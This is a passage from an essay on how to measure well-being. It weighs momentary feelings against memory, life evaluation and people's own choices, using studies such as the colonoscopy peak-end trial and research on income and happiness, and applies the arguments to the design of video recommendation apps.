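Loewenstein and Ubel asked people to recall how their feelings about past events had changed over time, and then to consider life with a disability. The exercise raised people's ratings of life with paraplegia or an amputation, but it had no significant effect on how much life they would give up, or what risk of death they would accept, to avoid such conditions. So people can expect to adapt emotionally and still be willing to sacrifice a lot for their health. The participants were imagining these conditions, though, so the experiment doesn't rule out a focusing illusion among the patients.

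Loewenstein and Ubel's explanation is that illness reduces what people can do, and people care about this even when their mood recovers. That seems right. If a government went by mood alone, it would have little reason to prevent spinal injuries. Alexandrova describes a similar problem, using the example of women whose upbringing has persuaded them that education is unnecessary or harmful. They may be content, but that doesn't show that they have lost nothing. A system that tracked only its users' feelings could miss any harm they had got used to, such as gradually losing touch with their friends.

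### Who decides what a moment was worth?

Researchers often ask people to rate their own happiness because they consider each person the best judge of it. Alexandrova argues that adding up momentary ratings conflicts with this reason for collecting them. The sum gives equal weight to every minute with the same rating, whether or not the person agrees. A man who values his family above his garden may think an hour with his children should count for more than an hour of weeding, even if both felt the same.

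Alexandrova also imagines being elated at a rival's failure and later feeling ashamed of it. Kahneman's method would count the shame as another unpleasant experience and leave the elation in the total. She objects that, on reflection, she might decide the elation should not count as happiness at all, because being morally satisfied with herself is part of what happiness means to her.

She accepts that nothing she decides later can change how the moment felt. She can therefore agree that the record describes her feelings accurately and still object to using it as the final judgment of her happiness. But if people are allowed to revise that judgment, their errors of memory may affect it again. The cold-water students, for example, judged the longer trial to be less bad when they looked back.

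The students were probably wrong about how much the trial had hurt, whereas the person who is ashamed of her elation remembers exactly how good it felt. Alexandrova's proposal for some cases uses this difference. An interviewer would show people the record of their feelings and let them adjust it in light of their values, so they would know how the moments had felt before deciding how much those moments should count.

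She also objects that Kahneman describes instant utility as the strength of a person's disposition to continue or interrupt an experience, but measures it by asking how good or bad the person feels, and the two can differ. A drug user may find the high pleasant and still wish to escape it. The opposite case is more relevant to the viewer who watched videos until half past eleven, because the viewer kept watching after the clips had gone flat. That part of the evening might score well as a disposition to continue, but would score close to zero as a feeling. Because people can want something without liking it, a system meant to track experience needs evidence of how people feel, not only of whether they continue.

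### What people say they would choose

If hedonism described what people want for themselves, they would choose whatever they expected to make them happiest. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues tested this in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (2012) with 2,699 people: 1,066 in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a nationally representative sample of 1,000 American adults, and 633 students at Cornell University. In a typical scenario, one job paid $80,000 and allowed seven and a half hours of sleep, and another paid $140,000 but allowed only six. Respondents said which job they would choose and which would give them a happier life. Most answered both questions, though some groups saw only one.

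The two answers agreed 83% of the time. In the other cases, people chose the option they expected to make them less happy. How often they did so depended heavily on what they were choosing. The table gives results for Cornell students who answered both questions, excluding those who expected no difference in happiness.

| First option or second option | Chose the first, expected the second to be happier | Chose the second, expected the first to be happier |
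|---|---|---|
| An apple or an orange | 2% | 3% |
| Going home for Thanksgiving or saving the airfare | 5% | 12% |
| More sleep or more income | 1% | 23% |
| A highly selective college or a more sociable one | 22% | 3% |
| Following a passion or a practical career | 3% | 35% |

In the career question, 38% of the students chose against their predicted happiness, nearly always for the practical career. Random mistakes would not favour one option so heavily. The students also rated the options on eleven other aspects of life, of which a sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status did most to explain the choices that predicted happiness did not. Predicted happiness was still by far the best single predictor, accounting for 38% of the variation in the students' choices, compared with 21% for the eleven other aspects combined.

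The study is an imperfect test of experienced utility because the choices were hypothetical and most of the questions asked about happiness with life as a whole. One group in Denver had a question closer to experienced utility, about which option would make them feel happier during a typical week. Their choices went against their predictions 17% of the time, compared with 11% for those asked about satisfaction with life. Asking the same person to choose and to predict may also have exaggerated the disagreement. When separate groups did each, the average gap between choices and predictions was about two-thirds as large.

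Adler, Dolan and Kavetsos (2017), in *Would you choose to be happy?*, found stronger support for experience. They asked nearly 13,000 people in the UK and the US to trade happiness against income, physical health, family, career success and education. On average, people preferred happiness to all of these except physical health. They also preferred feeling good to being satisfied with their lives or finding them worthwhile.

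This may be consistent with the finding that predictions of life satisfaction matched choices best, because participants in the studies answered different questions. People who predict which job will leave them more satisfied with life may already be considering its salary and status, which would make their prediction resemble a choice. Adler and colleagues instead presented satisfaction and good feelings as separate things to be traded against income or a career.

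### Mistakes or other aims?

Most of the people who chose less happiness in Benjamin and colleagues' survey were asked to predict their happiness, so they had not simply failed to think about it. Their predictions may have been wrong, but they expected to give up some happiness.

That could still be an error. The psychologist Christopher Hsee and his colleagues have argued that people give too little weight to their expected feelings and too much to things they can easily count, such as money. Consistent with this, in all seven scenarios where one option offered more money, people chose that option more often than they predicted it would make them happier.

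When Benjamin and colleagues asked the Cornell students about any such choices they might have made, only 7% called them a mistake, although 23% thought they would regret them. Many students said they had weighed their own happiness against that of family and friends, or short-lived happiness against long-term goals such as a career. People may be reluctant to admit mistakes, so the 7% is probably too low. The researchers also asked which option respondents would *want* themselves to choose. In 28% of cases the answer differed from the option they thought they would choose, which suggests some problems of self-control. But purpose, family and the other aims still helped explain the choices after the researchers excluded these cases.

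People seem to make similar trade-offs when the stakes are real. Alex Rees-Jones, one of the researchers, later studied medical students choosing where to train as doctors. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Happiness Isn't Everything*, he says that people often knowingly give up the most pleasant option for one that serves other ideals.

Most of these choices probably reflect other aims. The choices that favour money are the most doubtful, because people want money largely for what it will do for them, and they may overestimate that. If a student chooses the practical career to support her parents, however, a perfect forecast of her own feelings would not give her a reason to change her mind.

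### Where experience is the point

Experienced utility works best as a standard for choices like the one between the apple and the orange. Almost every student thought this choice made no difference to their purpose, family or social status, so they only had to weigh how much they would enjoy the fruit. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that most decisions in life may be minor ones like this. Predicted happiness explained choices least well in two of the scenarios they had modelled on important decisions in students' lives.

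Alexandrova reaches a similar position by a different argument. She thinks a sum of momentary feelings may be the correct measure for a painful medical procedure, where relieving unnecessary pain matters more than other concerns, but the wrong one for a court, where fairness matters more than the participants' feelings. Disabled people's feelings matter in deciding whether they need more social workers, but so do their dignity and autonomy. She concludes that choosing the measure is partly a moral decision and that the person concerned should have a say in it.

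Entertainment, like pain relief, should usually be judged by the quality of the experience, but the right standard also depends on the person's purpose. Two people may watch the same slow, upsetting film, one to relax after work and the other to understand a war in which their grandfather fought. A minute-by-minute record of displeasure would show that the film hadn't helped the first person relax. It would also show how unpleasant the second person found the film, but not whether they understood the war better afterward.

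## Does the way people remember their lives have a claim of its own?

A person's memory has a claim of its own when it is a judgement of how their life has gone, but not when it is only an estimate of how something felt. An estimate can be wrong, and a record of how the person felt at the time can correct it. Memories of pain may still be worth improving, because they can upset people and put them off things they need. Donald Redelmeier, Joel Katz and Daniel Kahneman ran a trial in which doctors improved such memories by making an unpleasant procedure slightly longer.

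### A longer procedure and a milder memory

For *Memories of colonoscopy*, researchers recruited 682 outpatients in Toronto in 1994 and 1995. A randomly chosen half had a standard colonoscopy. For the other half, the doctor finished the examination and then left the tip of the instrument in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. This was uncomfortable, but for many patients less so than the minutes before. The staff opened the envelope with a patient's assignment only in the final stage of the procedure, so they could not have treated the two groups differently until then. Procedures with the added interval lasted about a minute longer on average.

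| | Standard procedure | With added interval |
|---|---|---|
| Worst pain (0 to 10) | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Average pain in the last three minutes (0 to 10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Remembered discomfort (0 to 10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Ranked colonoscopy worst of eight unpleasant events | 14.0% | 8.3% |
| Had another colonoscopy later | 48% | 53% |

The improvement in memory was modest but very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence that it led people to return is weaker. The researchers followed patients through Ontario's billing records for a median of 5.3 years and found a difference of five percentage points in return rates, which could easily have arisen by chance.

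However, the standard group happened to include more people who were likely to return anyway. More of its patients had had a colonoscopy before (47% against 41%), and doctors found abnormalities in more of them (54% against 46%). After adjusting for these differences and the reason for the examination, the researchers found that the odds of returning were 41% higher with the added interval. The adjustment seems fair, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 96%, so the true effect could be negligible or large. Most of the apparent benefit was among patients who otherwise seemed unlikely to return, 43% of whom came back with the added interval and 32% without it.

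### Did the doctors do right?

The extra minute added little pain for each patient. Patients in the standard group had an average pain of 3.7 over about 27 minutes, or roughly 99 points in total, and an extra minute at 1.7 would add less than 2%. But the extra minute had no diagnostic use, and Kahneman and colleagues accept that patients would have preferred to have the instrument out. If only the pain felt before leaving the room counts, the doctors made patients slightly worse off.

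The best defence of the extra minute is that colonoscopy can find cancer early, and people who remember it as awful may not return for another. In the trial, 45% of those who ranked it as the worst of the eight events returned, compared with 64% of those who ranked it as the least bad. This defence applies only to patients who need another colonoscopy, and not all patients do.

The patients had given written consent to the trial, but nobody ever told them whether they had received the added interval. Researchers can defend this secrecy because knowing might have changed the patients' ratings, but it is harder to defend in ordinary practice. Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak-End Rule*, accepts that doctors needn't explain everything. For example, they routinely tell patients not to eat before surgery without saying why. But he argues that they should explain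 anything a patient is likely to consider significant, including extra pain with no immediate clinical benefit. A doctor also can't excuse the secrecy as a harmless nudge, since patients can't refuse something they don't know about.

Armitage also argues that the doctor uses pain as a means to a good end, which the doctrine of double effect forbids, though it sometimes permits harm that a person foresees but does not intend. This seems mistaken, because the last minute improves the memory by being mild, and a doctor would be delighted if that minute didn't hurt at all. But the objection about consent doesn't depend on the argument about double effect.

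The obvious solution is for a doctor to tell the patient beforehand that an extra minute at the end tends to leave people with a better memory of the procedure, and let the patient decide. Armitage worries that knowing this might destroy the effect, as knowing about a placebo can, though nobody tested that in the trial. Some patients might also decline, since people who compared the two cold-water trials on paper almost always chose the shorter one.

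It is therefore reasonable to give the extra minute to a patient who will need another colonoscopy and consents to it, but not to add it routinely in secret, especially when other ways to improve the memory don't add any pain. Redelmeier and his colleagues suggest being particularly gentle at the end, and Armitage mentions using painkillers to reduce the worst pain. Both would improve the experience as well as the memory.

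### Four reasons to care about a memory

People may care about the patients' memories for several reasons, which are easy to confuse. One is that a memory is a record of the experience. In the trial, it was a fairly good record of how intense the pain had been. Remembered discomfort correlated .56 with average pain, .44 with the worst pain and .33 with the pain in the last three minutes. It correlated only .10 with the length of the procedure. When nobody has recorded an experience as it happened, the person's memory may be the best evidence available. But because the memory matters here as evidence about the experience, more accurate evidence should take precedence.

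Memories also bring pleasure and pain of their own. Jon Elster and George Loewenstein discussed this in their 1992 chapter "Utility from memory and anticipation". The model in *Temporal Profiles of Instant Utility During Anticipation, Event, and Recall* adds the feelings people have before and after an event to those they have during it. So total utility already includes the pleasure and pain of remembering, as long as we count the time people spend looking back as part of the episode.

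Counting this time could change whether the extra minute was worthwhile. Suppose each minute a patient spent thinking about the colonoscopy was half a point less unpleasant because of the milder ending. About three and a half minutes of such thoughts, spread over several years, would make up for an extra minute of pain at 1.7. This is only an illustration, because nobody measured how often the patients thought about it or how they felt when they did.

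In *Endowment and Contrast Effects in Judgements of Well-being*, Tversky and Griffin distinguish the happiness a memory brings directly from its effect on the standard by which people judge later events. Someone who once heard a superb performance of a symphony may enjoy remembering it for years but be a little disappointed by every other performance. A long enough record of the person's feelings would include both effects.

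Memories also affect what people do next, which is why the doctors wanted to improve them. The value of that effect depends on what people then do. A better memory of a colonoscopy is useful if it brings back someone who needs screening. A video app could use the same method by saving its funniest clip for the end of the evening. The viewer would remember the evening more fondly and open the app again the next day. But if most of the next evening was as dull as the first, the better memory would have harmed them.

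Someone who thinks only experience matters could accept all of these reasons, because in each case the memory matters for what it reveals about experience or adds to it. Memory can have a claim of its own only as a person's judgment of their own life. For example, someone might look back on years that were unpleasant on the whole and judge that they were good years for them.

### Lives with equal totals

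The philosopher David Velleman argues in *Well-Being and Time* (1991) that the value of a life is not the sum of how well the person is doing at each moment. He imagines one life that begins with a deprived childhood and years of setbacks, and ends with success and a peaceful retirement. Another begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, and ends in disaster and a miserable old age. Even if the good and bad moments in the two lives match exactly, most people would think the life that improves is better.

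Velleman adds that if only the total mattered, we could say halfway through the biography of someone with a happy childhood that its subject was already "fifteen years to the good", whatever happened next. He thinks nobody reads biographies that way. This argument is not very strong, because people do sometimes think in these terms. For example, parents whose child dies at fifteen may take comfort in their child having had fifteen good years.

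Velleman is more convincing when he explains why the order of events matters. The philosopher Michael Slote had suggested that good things count for more when they come late in life. Velleman doubts this. He imagines offering a politician ten years of success, either in his thirties or in his fifties, without telling him anything else about his life. The politician would probably not care which he got. But he would care a great deal if he learned that the later success would follow a long struggle and the earlier one would precede a collapse. Velleman thinks the meaning of an event depends on how it connects to the rest of the person's life. An election victory would reward the politician's years of work, while a lottery win might leave him just as well off but would make that work irrelevant.

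Velleman's best example is about marriage. In one version of your life, you have ten unhappy years with your first spouse, then divorce and remarry happily. In another, the first marriage recovers after ten equally unhappy years, and you come to see those years as the foundation of your happiness. On any given day, you are equally well off in both versions. Velleman still thinks the second life is better, because its bad years led to the later happiness.

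This conflicts with the third axiom of Kahneman and colleagues' theory, which says that the value of one part of an episode can't depend on what the other parts contain. Someone who wants to keep the axiom could say that the people in the two marriages would feel differently about their pasts, and that this difference explains our preference. A later chapter by another philosopher, also titled *Well-Being and Time*, similarly allows that a life's story affects how well it goes only when it affects experience. Velleman's example rules out any difference in feeling, but it is hard to be sure that we have imagined the two lives without one. Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, also finds it plausible that an improving life is better, but treats why it is better as a separate question.

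If Velleman is right, a sum of moments can't be a complete measure of a life, but it doesn't follow that people's memories are the correct measure. In his example, the bad years are the foundation of the marriage because of what the couple did during them. Those years would still be the foundation if one of the couple forgot them entirely. A person can also tell a moving but false story about their life. A person's verdict is usually good evidence of how the parts of their life fit together, since few others know as much about it, but only if they have the facts roughly right.

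Velleman's argument does not support what the doctors in Toronto did either. The extra minute made patients think the procedure had hurt less than it did, but it did not turn the rest of the procedure into a worthwhile struggle.

### A kinder memory or a better life?

People can misjudge their lives in some of the same ways they misremember a medical procedure. They may give too little weight to how long things lasted. Someone whose marriage recovered after ten bad years might judge it much as they would if it had recovered after two. The eight extra bad years were still a loss, even if the couple learned something from them.

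A person's verdict on their life can also be improved without improving the life, as the added interval did on a small scale. A photo app that sent its users a cheerful selection of pictures every December might lead them to remember a better year than the one they had. If their verdict were the only standard, the company could claim to have improved their year, and a government could claim the same for successful propaganda. To avoid this, a standard based on people's verdicts has to require that they know what happened, so the record of moments is still needed as evidence.

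People's verdicts on their lives can also change over time. A person dying in pain may judge their life more harshly than they did at forty or sixty, and it isn't obvious why the last judgement should overrule the others. Velleman's account suggests that a late event should count when it bears on the meaning of earlier ones. The woman in Sumner's example, who found out that her partner had been deceiving her, had good reason to revise her view of their years together because she learned what they had really been. A painful final month usually changes nothing about the decades before it, but under the peak-end rule, people give weight to an ending regardless.

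### Does money improve the life or only the verdict on it?

Life evaluation is a broader judgement than the memory of an episode. When people say how satisfied they are with their lives, they may be thinking about their past, their health, their plans or how they compare with their neighbours. Researchers have studied the difference between life evaluation and everyday feelings most closely in relation to income.

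Kahneman and Deaton (2010), in *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, analysed more than 450,000 survey responses that Gallup collected in the United States in 2008 and 2009. Respondents evaluated their lives by placing themselves on a ladder from the worst possible life for them (0) to the best (10). They reported their emotional well-being by saying whether they had experienced feelings such as enjoyment, worry or sadness the previous day. Average life evaluation and emotional well-being both rose with income up to about $75,000 a year. Above that, emotional well-being improved no further, but life evaluation kept rising.

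Other circumstances also affected the two measures differently. Compared with people on lower incomes, those earning at least $4,000 a month reported slightly more positive feelings and stood higher on the ladder. People who had spent the previous day alone reported fewer positive feelings, and this gap was about seven times as large as the one between the income groups. They also stood lower on the ladder, but there the gap was only three-quarters as large as the income gap. Part of the contrast may arise because the questions about company and feelings concerned the same day. College graduates rated their lives more highly than other people, but their feelings were hardly better and they reported more stress.

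The famous $75,000 figure has not held up well. Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, used phones to ask 33,391 employed Americans at random moments how they felt, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. Average feelings improved just as much with each proportional increase in income above $80,000 as below it. One likely reason the results differ is that Gallup's questions allowed only yes or no. Most people with good incomes had already said yes to the questions about positive feelings, so their answers could not show further improvement.

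Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the phone data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), the three conclude that feelings level off only among the least happy 15 to 20% of people, at an income of about $100,000. They suggest that money does little for the miseries that remain at that income, such as bereavement or depression. Among the happiest people, feelings improved faster above $100,000 than below it. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, disputes this compromise, pointing out that the researchers took the threshold from the 2010 study instead of estimating it from the new data.

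These studies no longer support the idea that, above a certain income, money improves only people's opinion of their lives. They still suggest that income is more closely related to that opinion than to feelings. In Killingsworth's data, the correlation with income was .17 for life satisfaction and .09 for feelings, so income accounted for about 3% of the variation in satisfaction and less than 1% of the variation in feelings. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness, but Are Richer People Less Happy in Their Daily Lives?* (2022) reviews some other surveys that found no relationship between income and daily happiness. All these results compare richer people with poorer ones, so they can't show how much a pay rise would change a particular person's life satisfaction or feelings.

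The choice of question matters as well. The image of a ladder may itself make people think about money, as the title of *The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth* indicates. That would strengthen the link between their answers and their income. *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril's Ladder* (Padgett, Felton and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two common measures of life evaluation are not interchangeable. The ladder can't account for the whole gap, though, because Killingsworth also found a gap with a question about satisfaction.

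Unemployment produces an even sharper contrast. In 2010 Andreas Knabe and colleagues reported that unemployed people felt about as good over a whole day as people with jobs. They enjoyed similar activities less, but they also spent less time working, which people tend not to enjoy. Yet unemployed people are much less satisfied with their lives, and most of them badly want a job. A system that tracked only average feelings might have no reason to help them find one.

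### Kahneman changes his mind

For years, Kahneman regarded experience as the reality and life evaluation as a biased judgement of it, but his research gradually made him doubt this. Satisfaction seemed to depend largely on conventional success, while feelings depended more on whether people were with someone they liked. When people made long-term plans, they seemed to pursue success. In remarks from 2018 that Quartz reported in *A Nobel Prize-winning psychologist says most people don't really want to be happy*, he said that people don't try to maximise their happiness: "They actually want to maximize their satisfaction with themselves and with their lives."

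Kahneman's position was less definite than the conversion from happiness to life satisfaction that some accounts describe. In 2022 he said he had given up on happiness only "as the solution" and had not adopted life evaluation in its place. He described himself as "totally puzzled and baffled" and said he had moved on to other problems.

He may also have been too confident about what people want. The behavioural scientist Paul Dolan asked a few hundred students at the London School of Economics to choose between satisfaction with their lives and day-to-day happiness, and about 60% chose satisfaction. The question was hypothetical and the students are not typical of the population, but the split suggests that people disagree about which matters more.

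Dolan also objected that people often mispredict what will make them feel good, so their goals may be a poor guide to which measure researchers should use. Kahneman replied that he had long-term goals in mind, and that he didn't know what it would mean to maximise experience over a lifetime. He had been troubled that his theory of well-being "didn't correspond to what people wanted for themselves". That is a serious problem for the theory if what people want for themselves determines what is good for them.

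## Should a person's own choices settle what benefits them?

A person's choices are often good evidence of what benefits them, but they can't settle it, because people sometimes choose by mistake and sometimes choose for someone else's sake. A separate reason to go along with people's choices is that it is their life and their decision. For example, a waiter may be fairly sure that a customer won't like the tripe and still think he ought to bring it.

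These arguments are easy to confuse. The evidential argument is that people usually know what is good for them, so each kind of mistake that psychologists discover weakens it. The argument from respect doesn't depend on people being right, so it can't show that what they chose was good for them.

### Does a choice of more pain deserve respect?

Near the end of their 1997 paper, Kahneman and colleagues question *consumer sovereignty*, the principle that consumers themselves should decide what is worth having. Most of the cold-water students had asked to repeat the trial that contained more pain. Kahneman and colleagues ask whether preferences that show "almost total duration neglect" deserve respect, but don't answer directly. They say they are not defending paternalism, which means interfering with people's decisions for their own good. They reject only one of the usual arguments against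 it, that people should be left alone because they generally know what is good for them. They think it is sounder to oppose interference because freedom is valuable and there is a high risk that those with the power to coerce will abuse it.

Their challenge therefore concerns only the evidential argument, and it is limited. Their experiments used short episodes that people went through passively. They expect the claim that people maximise utility to be roughly true in many situations and badly wrong in others. If so, a designer has to work out which kind of situation users are in. A choice between two familiar songs is probably reliable evidence of what benefits the user, but a choice about how long to keep watching may not be.

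Kahneman and colleagues raise the question with the amnesic patient and his two toasters, but his case is easier than the students' because he has no preference between the toasters. A neighbour who unplugged the left one would spare him the shocks without going against anything he wanted. The students preferred the longer trial, so an experimenter who gave them the shorter one would have reduced their pain by overruling their choice.

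The worry about abuse also applies to a company that can't coerce anyone but controls what its users see. If the company could set aside their choices whenever it thought it knew better, it would often have a financial interest in that judgment.

### When is a choice good evidence?

Daniel Hausman accepts the evidential argument, but only within limits. Hausman (2012), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, argues that satisfying someone's preferences is not what makes their life go well, even if the preferences are rational and informed. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, give two reasons for separating preferences from welfare. First, people don't always choose in their own interest. A phone call to a dying friend, for example, is not evidence that the caller expected to be better off for making it. Second, even when people do choose in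 their own interest, false beliefs can lead them to prefer what is worse for them.

Preferences can still indicate what benefits a person. Hausman, quoted in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016), says they must be self-interested, well informed and undistorted to be relied on for this. His examples of distortion include inertia, inattention, conformity and addiction. He also uses "preference" to mean the ranking a person reaches after thinking about everything they consider relevant. A viewing log may contain very few preferences in this sense. The viewer who let one clip run into the next until half past eleven was probably not comparing the evening's options.

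*A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* supports the older view that welfare consists of satisfying informed preferences, so preferences are not just evidence of what benefits a person. On the simplest version, the phone call benefits the caller just because the caller, knowing all the facts, wanted to make it. This seems to stretch the word "benefit", since it makes self-sacrifice almost impossible.

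Sarch (2015) argues that Hausman and McPherson still need to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough as evidence of well-being, or at least that they are the best evidence available. The comparison with other evidence is more useful to a designer, because a fallible choice may still be a better guide than a hurried rating. Which is the better guide can differ between picking a song and picking a career.

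### The freedom to want something else later

The economist Robert Sugden defends choice without claiming that people choose well. His 2004 paper *The opportunity criterion* separates consumer sovereignty from the assumption that people have consistent preferences. His criterion is that people should have the opportunity, whenever they face a choice, to satisfy whatever preferences they then want to act on. He thinks economists misunderstand "sovereignty" if they take it to mean that somebody should count each person's preferences when judging the social good. A sovereign "expresses her will, and her subjects obey," as he writes in *Opportunity and Preference Learning*; she doesn't report a preference to an observer who decides how much weight it deserves.

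A comparison with pensions shows why people might want this for themselves. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden points out that a thirty-year-old choosing a pension plan can prefer a larger pension without knowing whether they will spend it at seventy on a cruise, on nursing care or on a bequest to stray dogs. They trust their older self to decide. Sugden thinks people can regard all their future choices this way, even if they will want things that they don't want now.

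This avoids the problem of duration neglect. By Sugden's standard, the cold-water students did well enough if they were free to pick either trial. But he doesn't try to say which trial was better for them, so his argument doesn't support inferring what benefits people from what they choose. It also gives little guidance to a recommender system, which has to decide what to put at the top. The criterion favours making more things available, but a catalogue of a million videos offers the same opportunities in any order.

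The economist Christian Schubert objects in *Opportunity and Preference Learning* (2015) that people sometimes want to restrict their own future choices. Someone trying to quit smoking, for example, may not want a shop to be open at midnight. In his reply, which has the same title, Sugden accepts that such cases exist and that his criterion may need amending for them. He also admits that markets handle them badly, because if one company sells a way to bind yourself, a competitor will soon sell a way out. But he considers these cases exceptional, though he gives no figures. They may be exceptional in weekly shopping, which is his example, but this is less obvious for apps that people open dozens of times a day.

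### What follows when two choices conflict?

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, offer a method for people whose choices are inconsistent. A person *unambiguously* chooses one option over another if they never pick the second when the first is available. The method then counts the first option as better for them, but it gives no ranking when neither option is unambiguously chosen over the other.

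Suppose our viewer can spend Monday evening, from ten o'clock, on a novel, on videos or on a shopping channel.

| When the viewer chooses | Choice for Monday at ten |
|---|---|
| Sunday afternoon | The novel |
| Monday at ten | Videos |

Suppose also that the viewer never picks the shopping channel when either the novel or the videos are available. Then the novel and the videos are both better than the shopping channel, but the viewer's choices don't settle which of the two is better. A designer who insists on ranking them needs some other standard.

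Either choice could be treated as the real one. The viewer made Sunday's choice calmly, which counts in its favor, but Bernheim and Rangel note that others could favor the choice made on the spot, since people may appreciate a pleasure properly only when it is in front of them and take too intellectual a view of it from a distance. Asking the viewer which choice should count doesn't help. To affect Monday evening, the viewer has to answer by ten on Monday, and an earlier answer is given from a distance, as Sunday's choice was, so it can't settle whether choices from a distance are better than choices on the spot.

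The method gives a clearer answer when one of the choices rests on an identifiable error. Sugden recounts Bernheim's example of Norma, who chooses between a yellow box of pears and a red box of apples. She misremembers what she was told about the contents and takes the yellow box, thinking it contains bananas. If she had looked inside, she would have taken the red one. Bernheim and Rangel would discard her mistaken choice, keep the one she would make after looking, and conclude that the red box is better for her. They call a choice a mistake only if the person misunderstood what was on offer and would choose differently without the misunderstanding.

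Suppose the viewer chose the videos on Monday expecting them to last ten minutes, and they lasted two hours. We could then discard Monday's choice and conclude that the novel was better. But if the viewer chose the novel on Sunday after confusing it with another by the same author, we would discard Sunday's choice and conclude that the videos were better. If the viewer was just tired on Monday and knew exactly what was on offer, we would have no such reason to discard either choice.

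Bernheim and Rangel allow evidence from outside a person's choices, including evidence from neuroscience, to show that some of those choices are mistaken. They argue that repeated drug use damages the brain's ability to forecast rewards when reminders of the drug are present. They therefore set aside the choices addicts make around such reminders and rely on the commitments they make at other times. The same argument about a video app would need similar evidence that the app's cues distort what users expect, not just evidence that users find the app hard to resist.

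The cold-water experiment is a hard case for this method. We can discard the choices of students who thought the long trial was the shorter one. The others may still have been wrong about which trial contained more pain, and Bernheim and Rangel count failures of memory as grounds for discarding a choice. But Kahneman later reported that explaining the difference to participants did not change their preference. If they understood the explanation, they no longer misunderstood anything, so the method would have to accept both that preference and the opposite one, which people express when they compare the two pain records. Anyone still sure that the shorter trial was better for the participants must be relying on experienced utility, not choice.

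### Who decides what counts as an error?

A more ambitious fix is to go by what people would choose under better conditions. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised "nudging" people towards better decisions, want to make people better off by their own judgement. Infante and colleagues report that Thaler and Sunstein consider a decision bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

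Judging benefit by what a person would choose if well informed still differs from judging it by experienced utility. Better information corrects false beliefs about how things will feel, but it doesn't make people care only about how things feel. Freud, for example, would probably still have refused strong painkillers with better information.

It is harder to say what a person's corrected choice would be. In one experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up. Other students, who could choose between a mug and money, valued the mug at $3.12. Having just been given a mug is a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, so at least one of these values is wrong, but the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

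Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen found a similar pattern when they asked workers to pick a free snack for delivery a week later. Workers were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack, such as a Mars bar, if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were presumably hungrier, than if they chose after lunch. A hungry person may overestimate how much they will want the Mars bar, but someone who has just eaten may underestimate it. A designer who corrects for hunger by treating the after-lunch choice as accurate is therefore favoring the healthier snack.

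Infante and colleagues think that the whole approach assumes an "inner rational agent", a perfectly consistent chooser trapped inside an ordinary human mind. They test the idea with a man called Joe, who takes whichever of cake or fruit the cafeteria displays at the front. They then imagine someone with Joe's tastes and feelings who also has unlimited knowledge, intelligence and willpower. If Joe's values don't settle how to weigh health against taste, these extra powers won't settle it either. This man could follow the display, as Joe does, without any error of reasoning. The same doubt applies to models that divide a platform user into an impulsive part and a reflective one, since the reflective part may have no settled answer.

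Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, argues that preferences can be corrected without assuming an inner rational agent. He relies on *structural rationality*, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how the person reasons. This may rescue the concept, but in practice consistency doesn't settle which correction to make, since Joe could make his choices consistent by always taking the cake or by always taking the fruit.

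Some corrections are much less controversial. If two suppliers sell identical electricity, Infante and colleagues accept that a customer who picks the more expensive tariff has made a mistake, because everyone can agree which price is lower. But even corrections of fact can be disputed. Bernheim and two colleagues asked people how much an investment was worth to them, sometimes stating the final payout and sometimes only the rate of return. For example, a payout of about $197 could also be described as $100 earning 7% a year for ten years. When someone who misunderstood compound interest valued the same investment differently under the two descriptions, the researchers treated the valuation based on the payout as correct.

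Sugden objects that a payout and a rate of return are like two languages, neither more correct than the other, and that failing to understand the mathematics doesn't prove a person's everyday decisions are wrong. He is right that a test of someone's knowledge is weak evidence of what they believed when they chose. But if a saver thinks $100 at 7% will grow to $170 in ten years, she is wrong about how much money she will get, and telling her so doesn't impose anyone's values on her.

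It is fairly neutral to correct what people believe about their options, such as the price, the contents or how long something will take. But correcting their mood, their patience or the weight they give to health usually means favoring one of their conflicting choices over another, and they might not agree with which one is favored.

### An instruction, a plan and a click

Our viewer might tell the app to stop showing football, on Sunday set a ten o'clock limit for the week ahead, and on Monday tap on another clip at a quarter past ten. All three are choices, and the app logs them all, but respecting choice requires something different in each case.

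The instruction about football is the closest to Sugden's picture of a sovereign, because the viewer has told the system what they want and expects it to comply. Tapping on a clip is also a choice, and the app respects it fully by playing the clip, but the viewer hasn't asked for ten more like it tomorrow. A system that infers such a wish is using the tap as evidence. Defending that inference requires the evidential argument, with all of Hausman's conditions, and it isn't enough to say that the system only gives people what they choose.

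Maximising clicks is even harder to defend as respect for people's choices, because the system tries to influence the choices it is meant to follow. In a 2010 paper that Infante and colleagues discuss, Hausman and Welch call it "shaping" to exploit flaws in people's decision-making so that they choose one option over another. They think shaping reduces people's control over their own choices even when the aim is to benefit them. If an app shows a cliffhanger at ten o'clock because this keeps people watching, the app partly causes the extra viewing, so it would be circular to count that viewing as what the viewers want.

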